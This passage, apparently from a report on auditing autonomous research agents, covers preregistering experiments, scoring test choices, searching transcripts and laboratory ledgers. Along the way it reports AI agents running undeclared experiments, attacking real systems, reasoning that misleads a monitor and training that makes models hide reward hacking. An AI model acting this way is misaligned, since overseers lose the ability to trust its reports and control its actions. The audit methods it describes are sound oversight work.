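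Yan's results suggest that human approval often achieves less than intended. This is an argument against plans that rely on people to approve requests all day. It is a much weaker argument against fixed limits that the agent cannot change, because those limits keep working when nobody is paying attention.

The disagreement will matter more once agents decide what to mix as well as what to measure. Liu and colleagues have this in mind as the next step, with the agent choosing a new reaction and a person or an approved machine preparing it. They suggest having a separate chemical-safety agent assess the hazards before anyone approves the campaign. The approval card would then need to show that assessment, and the approver would need to know enough chemistry to challenge it.

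## Auditing an agent's experiments afterwards

The Toronto approval card listed which wells the agent could measure, but not why it might choose one over another. An auditor needs to know what the agent expected when it made each choice. A log of commands and results is not enough, because people who already know a result can make almost any experiment look like a sensible way to get it.

### What to write down before each experiment

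Suppose the web service is slow again. This time the agent has three hypotheses, and it wants to roll back the software, which means returning to the previous release, for ten minutes. Its record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is the service slow? |
| Hypotheses and their probabilities | Database fault 0.5, network fault 0.3, faulty new release 0.2 |
| Chosen experiment | Roll back the release for ten minutes |
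| Predicted results | 10 pages per second if the database or the network is at fault, 16 if the release is; typical measurement error 3 |
| Options rejected | Send traffic over a backup network link (predicted 10, 14 and 10); restart the database (disconnects customers) |
| Expected side effects | Customers lose the new search page for ten minutes |

The recorded probabilities and predictions let an auditor recalculate how much the agent could expect to learn. Without a record of the options the agent rejected, the auditor couldn't tell whether it took a risk because no safer test would do or because it never looked for one. If the rollback also logs every customer out, the auditor can see that the agent either misunderstood the system or left something out.

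Records also let auditors check whether an agent is honest with itself. Suppose the rollback gives 16 pages per second. If errors are normally distributed and of the size in the table, that result is about seven times as likely if the release is at fault as if it is not, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a faulty release from 20 to 65 percent. If the agent still records 20 percent in its next entry, it has ignored its own evidence. The Anthropic research model that explained away signs of the real internet might have failed this check if it had written down its predictions first.

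An auditor can also compare an agent's predictions with the actual results over many experiments. If the agent gives its expected result a 90 percent chance in each of 50 records, the expected result should occur in about 45 of them. If it occurs in only 30, the agent is overconfident, and the auditor should distrust any calculation that uses its probabilities.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated yeast experiments two decades ago, logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form so that people could audit every claim. Developers today usually publish less. Of the 24 research systems in the survey, most of them for computational research, 83 percent had publicly released code, but only 38 percent had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices)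 needed to reproduce a run. Auditors need the traces to see what a system did, because the code shows only what it could have done. Some developers may keep fuller records in private.

### Preregistration for agents

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and their planned measurements and analysis in a dated registry before they collect data. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation that the researchers thought of afterwards. They can also notice unpublished trials, for example when a team registers five and publishes one.

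Agents need this discipline at least as much as people do, because they can run so many experiments. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, as many as Karpathy's agent tried in two days, and none of them has any real effect. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the agent will have about 35 apparent successes, and any one of them would look like a discovery if the agent reported it alone. Ding and colleagues list this kind of selection after the fact among the reasons to doubt a paper written by an agent.

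An agent can fill in a preregistration record in seconds, while a research team takes days. The program between the agent and its tools can block any experiment that lacks a record, and store each record with a timestamp where the agent cannot change it. A company that wants to keep its plans secret can give an outside auditor only a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anybody edited the record later.

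An agent that chooses each experiment based on the results of the last cannot list them all at the start, but it can register how it will choose, when it will stop and what will count as success, then add a short record before each experiment. The agents in the Tokyo diamond experiment did something close to this. They fixed their criteria in advance, so they could not count their first full run as a success. They changed the procedure afterwards, which is legitimate as long as the change is a dated amendment and the failed run stays in the record.

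An agent can get around the rule in two obvious ways. It can run an experiment first and register it only if it works, so an auditor should compare the registry with the instrument's own log. In the Toronto trial, this comparison would have revealed the 12 injections outside the campaign. An agent can also decline to call something an experiment, so it is safer to require a record for certain kinds of action, whatever purpose the agent gives.

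### Scoring the choice

With the record in hand, an auditor can ask whether the agent picked a reasonable test. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, proposes a score that needs little more than a pocket calculator. For a test e, it is

V(e) = Σ p(h) × (m(h, e) − μ(e))²

where the sum runs over the hypotheses, p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, m(h, e) is the result it predicts, and μ(e) is the average prediction, weighted by the probabilities. This is the variance of the predictions. If every hypothesis predicts the same result, the score is zero and the test is pointless.

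For the rollback, the average prediction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2, and the score is

0.5 × 1.2² + 0.3 × 1.2² + 0.2 × 4.8² = 5.76

The backup link has the same average, 11.2, but a score of only 3.36.

Guo also splits the score into one part for each pair of hypotheses:

V(e) = Σ p(h) × p(h′) × (m(h, e) − m(h′, e))²

where the sum runs over all pairs. The split shows which explanations a test would separate:

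| Pair | Rollback | Backup link |
|---|---|---|
| Database or network | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0² = 0 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 4² = 2.40 |
| Database or release | 0.5 × 0.2 × 6² = 3.60 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0² = 0 |
| Network or release | 0.3 × 0.2 × 6² = 2.16 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 4² = 0.96 |
| Total | 5.76 | 3.36 |

Separating a database fault from a faulty release contributes 62.5 percent of the rollback's score. An agent that chooses the backup link instead of the rollback gives up more than 40 percent of the available score, so it should give the auditor a reason. The reason could be cost or safety, for instance if the previous release has a security hole. It could also be that the team's decision depends on telling two particular hypotheses apart. If the team has to send out either a database engineer or a network engineer tonight, the rollback can't help it choose, because the database and network hypotheses both predict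 10 pages per second.

A more technical reason is measurement precision. Guo proves that, when the measurement error is the same for every test and hypothesis, the score ranks tests in the same order as a criterion George Box and William Hill published in 1967. The score's ranking also matches that of expected information gain as long as the predicted differences are small compared with the error. When the measurement is very precise, expected information gain can reverse the order. If the agent could measure pages per second almost exactly, the expected gain would be 0.72 bits for the rollback and 0.88 for the backup link, because the backup link would settle the more uncertain question of whether the network is at fault. An agent that planned to average many measurements could therefore be right to prefer the backup link.

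If some measurements are noisier than others, the score becomes less reliable. In Guo's simulations, it picked the same test as the exact Box–Hill criterion 81.2 percent of the time when the noise varied mildly, but only 25.7 percent when the noise varied a lot. A low score is thus a good reason to question the agent, but it does not prove that the agent chose badly.

The score's advantage is speed. With 100 hypotheses and 200 possible tests, Guo's program scored all the tests in about 10 microseconds, compared with 58 milliseconds for expected information gain. At those speeds, checking a million choices would take ten seconds instead of 16 hours.

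But the score depends on the hypotheses and predictions the agent supplies. An agent could write predictions that make a test it already wanted to run look good. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes offers some protection against this. The score also won't show if the true explanation is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, and an auditor has to know the subject to notice that it is missing.

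### Seeking information or seeking a score

Guo also tested what happens when an investigator picks experiments for their expected score instead of for what they would reveal. The task was to explain why a simple program recognised handwritten digits well. Guo planted two shortcuts in the data, extra signals that could give away the answer, and created six versions by varying the strength of the shortcuts and the digits. The investigator had to identify which version it had, using up to four tests, such as removing a shortcut or scrambling the images. It used the same predictions and updated its probabilities in the same way under every rule for choosing tests. The table gives the share of versions identified correctly.

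| Rule for choosing tests | After one test | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest variance score | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| At random | 82.9% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Best test of the favourite hypothesis | 80.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Highest expected accuracy of the program | 62.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% |

The variance rule scored 0.8975 averaged over the whole budget, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing at random scored 0.8650, and the score-seeking rule did worse than that, at 0.7825, probably because tests that leave accuracy high disturb little and so reveal little. Expected information gain scored slightly higher than the variance rule, but the difference could be due to chance.

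These causes were planted in a small, artificial problem, but an auditor can look for the same pattern. If an agent's tests regularly have low variance scores and high expected values on the measure that earns its reward, the agent is probably trying to raise that measure and neglecting the research question.

Repeatedly testing a favourite hypothesis is a subtler fault. Guo models this habit as a rule that picks the test that best separates the favourite from the average of its rivals. In the slow web service example, the rule rates the rollback and the backup link equally, because for both tests the favoured database hypothesis predicts 10 and the other two hypotheses average 12.4. In a separate set of simulations with rather inaccurate predictions, this rule led to the right explanation 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for the variance score.

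### Searching millions of transcripts

Records cover only the experiments that an agent declares. To find the others, an auditor has to search transcripts, which are the full records of what agents reasoned, did and saw. A large developer has far too many transcripts for people to read.

An audit can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to look for cases of its models attacking real systems. The agents searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts from exercises where a model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, the outside investigator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

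Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with security. It worked in two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious. Without the first stage, Claude would have had to read 52 times as many transcripts. However, nobody reviews the transcripts that the first stage passes over. Looking for web addresses is a suitable way to find attacks over the internet, but it would miss an agent that probed its grader on a disconnected computer. An auditor looking for undeclared experiments would need other signs, such as near-identical actions with one detail changed.

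Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search works. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and these four had already been found once, so they may be easier to find than most. An auditor could measure the miss rate by planting invented cases among the real transcripts. If a search finds all of 59 planted cases, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of cases like them. However, it is hard to invent cases that resemble the ones nobody has found yet.

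### When the written reasoning misleads

A transcript records what an agent did and what it wrote while deciding. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth. The monitor has two parts: Claude Opus 4.8, which is given instructions on what to look for, and a second filter.

The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

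Monitors should still use an agent's reasoning. The monitor did flag the internal research model, but probably only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had done. The monitor did not flag the commands and results alone. For these two cases, it would be sensible to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and to follow up a warning from either run. This doubles the computing required and will produce more false alarms.

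Training can also change how much a model's reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalised signs of reward hacking in the model's written reasoning. According to the findings quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

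Suppose the model hacks 100 tasks at the start, and the number of hacks rises by 26 percent, the same increase as in the features of its solutions. An auditor who counts only the hacks the model mentions would find 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might report an improvement even though the true number had risen from 100 to 126.

An auditor should ask the developer whether training ever penalised or rewarded the model's written reasoning. If it did, the absence of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved well. Even without such training, some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. An agent's experiment record calls for the same caution, because the agent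 wrote that too. The predictions in the record are more useful than the stated motives, because an auditor can compare the predictions with the results.

### What laboratory logs can add

In a laboratory, instruments keep logs that do not depend on the agent's account of itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, discuss several standards that could support an audit and propose a ledger of their own:

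| Scheme | What it describes | What an auditor could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | The commands and properties of each instrument | Checking that a command was valid for that instrument |
| PROV-O | The data, activities, people and programs behind a result | Tracing a result back to its origins |
| ProvONE | The same, plus the steps of a scientific workflow | Comparing the planned steps with the ones that ran |
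| RO-Crate | A package of research files with descriptions | Getting the data and code together |
| Zhang and colleagues' ledger | Every observation, proposal, safety decision, command and reply, each linked to its cause | Finding where something went wrong |

The links to causes are the most useful addition. Suppose a well ends up empty when it should contain 50 microlitres. The agent may have asked for the wrong well, a safety check may have blocked the command, or the pump may have jammed. A list of final results would look the same in all three cases. With the ledger, the auditor can trace the agent's proposal through the safety decision to the pump's reply and see which one happened.

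Inaccurate clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If a heater's clock runs 40 seconds slow, its log can show the temperature rising before anyone requested heat. Zhang and colleagues warn that the order in which messages arrive cannot establish what caused what across machines, so their design records how far each clock is off. In the diamond experiment, the timing of a jump in the signal linked it to somebody switching on the lights. The ledger also marks measurements that are missing, out of date or filled in with estimates, so an auditor can tell whether the agent ignored a reading or never received one.

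Zhang and colleagues have an initial version of the control software, but they have not yet validated the system on hardware or built the connections to PROV-O and SiLA 2. A laboratory that needs logs now would do better to start with an established standard. Whichever it chooses, it will probably have to add an entry for the agent's hypotheses, predictions and rejected options, linked to the command that followed. The schemes in the table were designed mainly to describe what happened, and an auditor also needs to know what the agent expected to happen.

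### Who should do the auditing

The agent should not audit itself. Ding and colleagues mention that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged the work of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, but in 2026 Mythos 5 misled a monitor built on another Claude model. A monitor from a different developer might not share the agent's blind spots, though nobody seems to have tested this on these transcripts.

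Much of the audit needs no judgement. An ordinary program can check that every experiment has a complete record, that the record was written before the experiment ran, and that each set of probabilities follows from the last. It can also calculate the variance scores and flag choices that look poor and have no stated reason. Somebody who knows the subject should read those, along with a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, an agent or the people running it could learn which experiments nobody looks at.

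That reader should not depend on the experiment's success, which rules out the team that deployed the agent and, for serious incidents, everyone at the company. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a reasonable model for serious incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement helped even before METR had published anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing the transcripts. An outside auditor should also be able to choose which transcripts to examine, because a gap like the one in July's search can remain hidden if the company chooses them.

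Outside auditors are scarce, and the eight weeks in METR's initial agreement is little time to investigate even a few incidents. It makes sense to reserve these auditors for experiments on people, irreversible losses, and cases where the records do not match the logs. When there is a mismatch, the auditor also needs the power to suspend the agent's permission to experiment until someone explains it.
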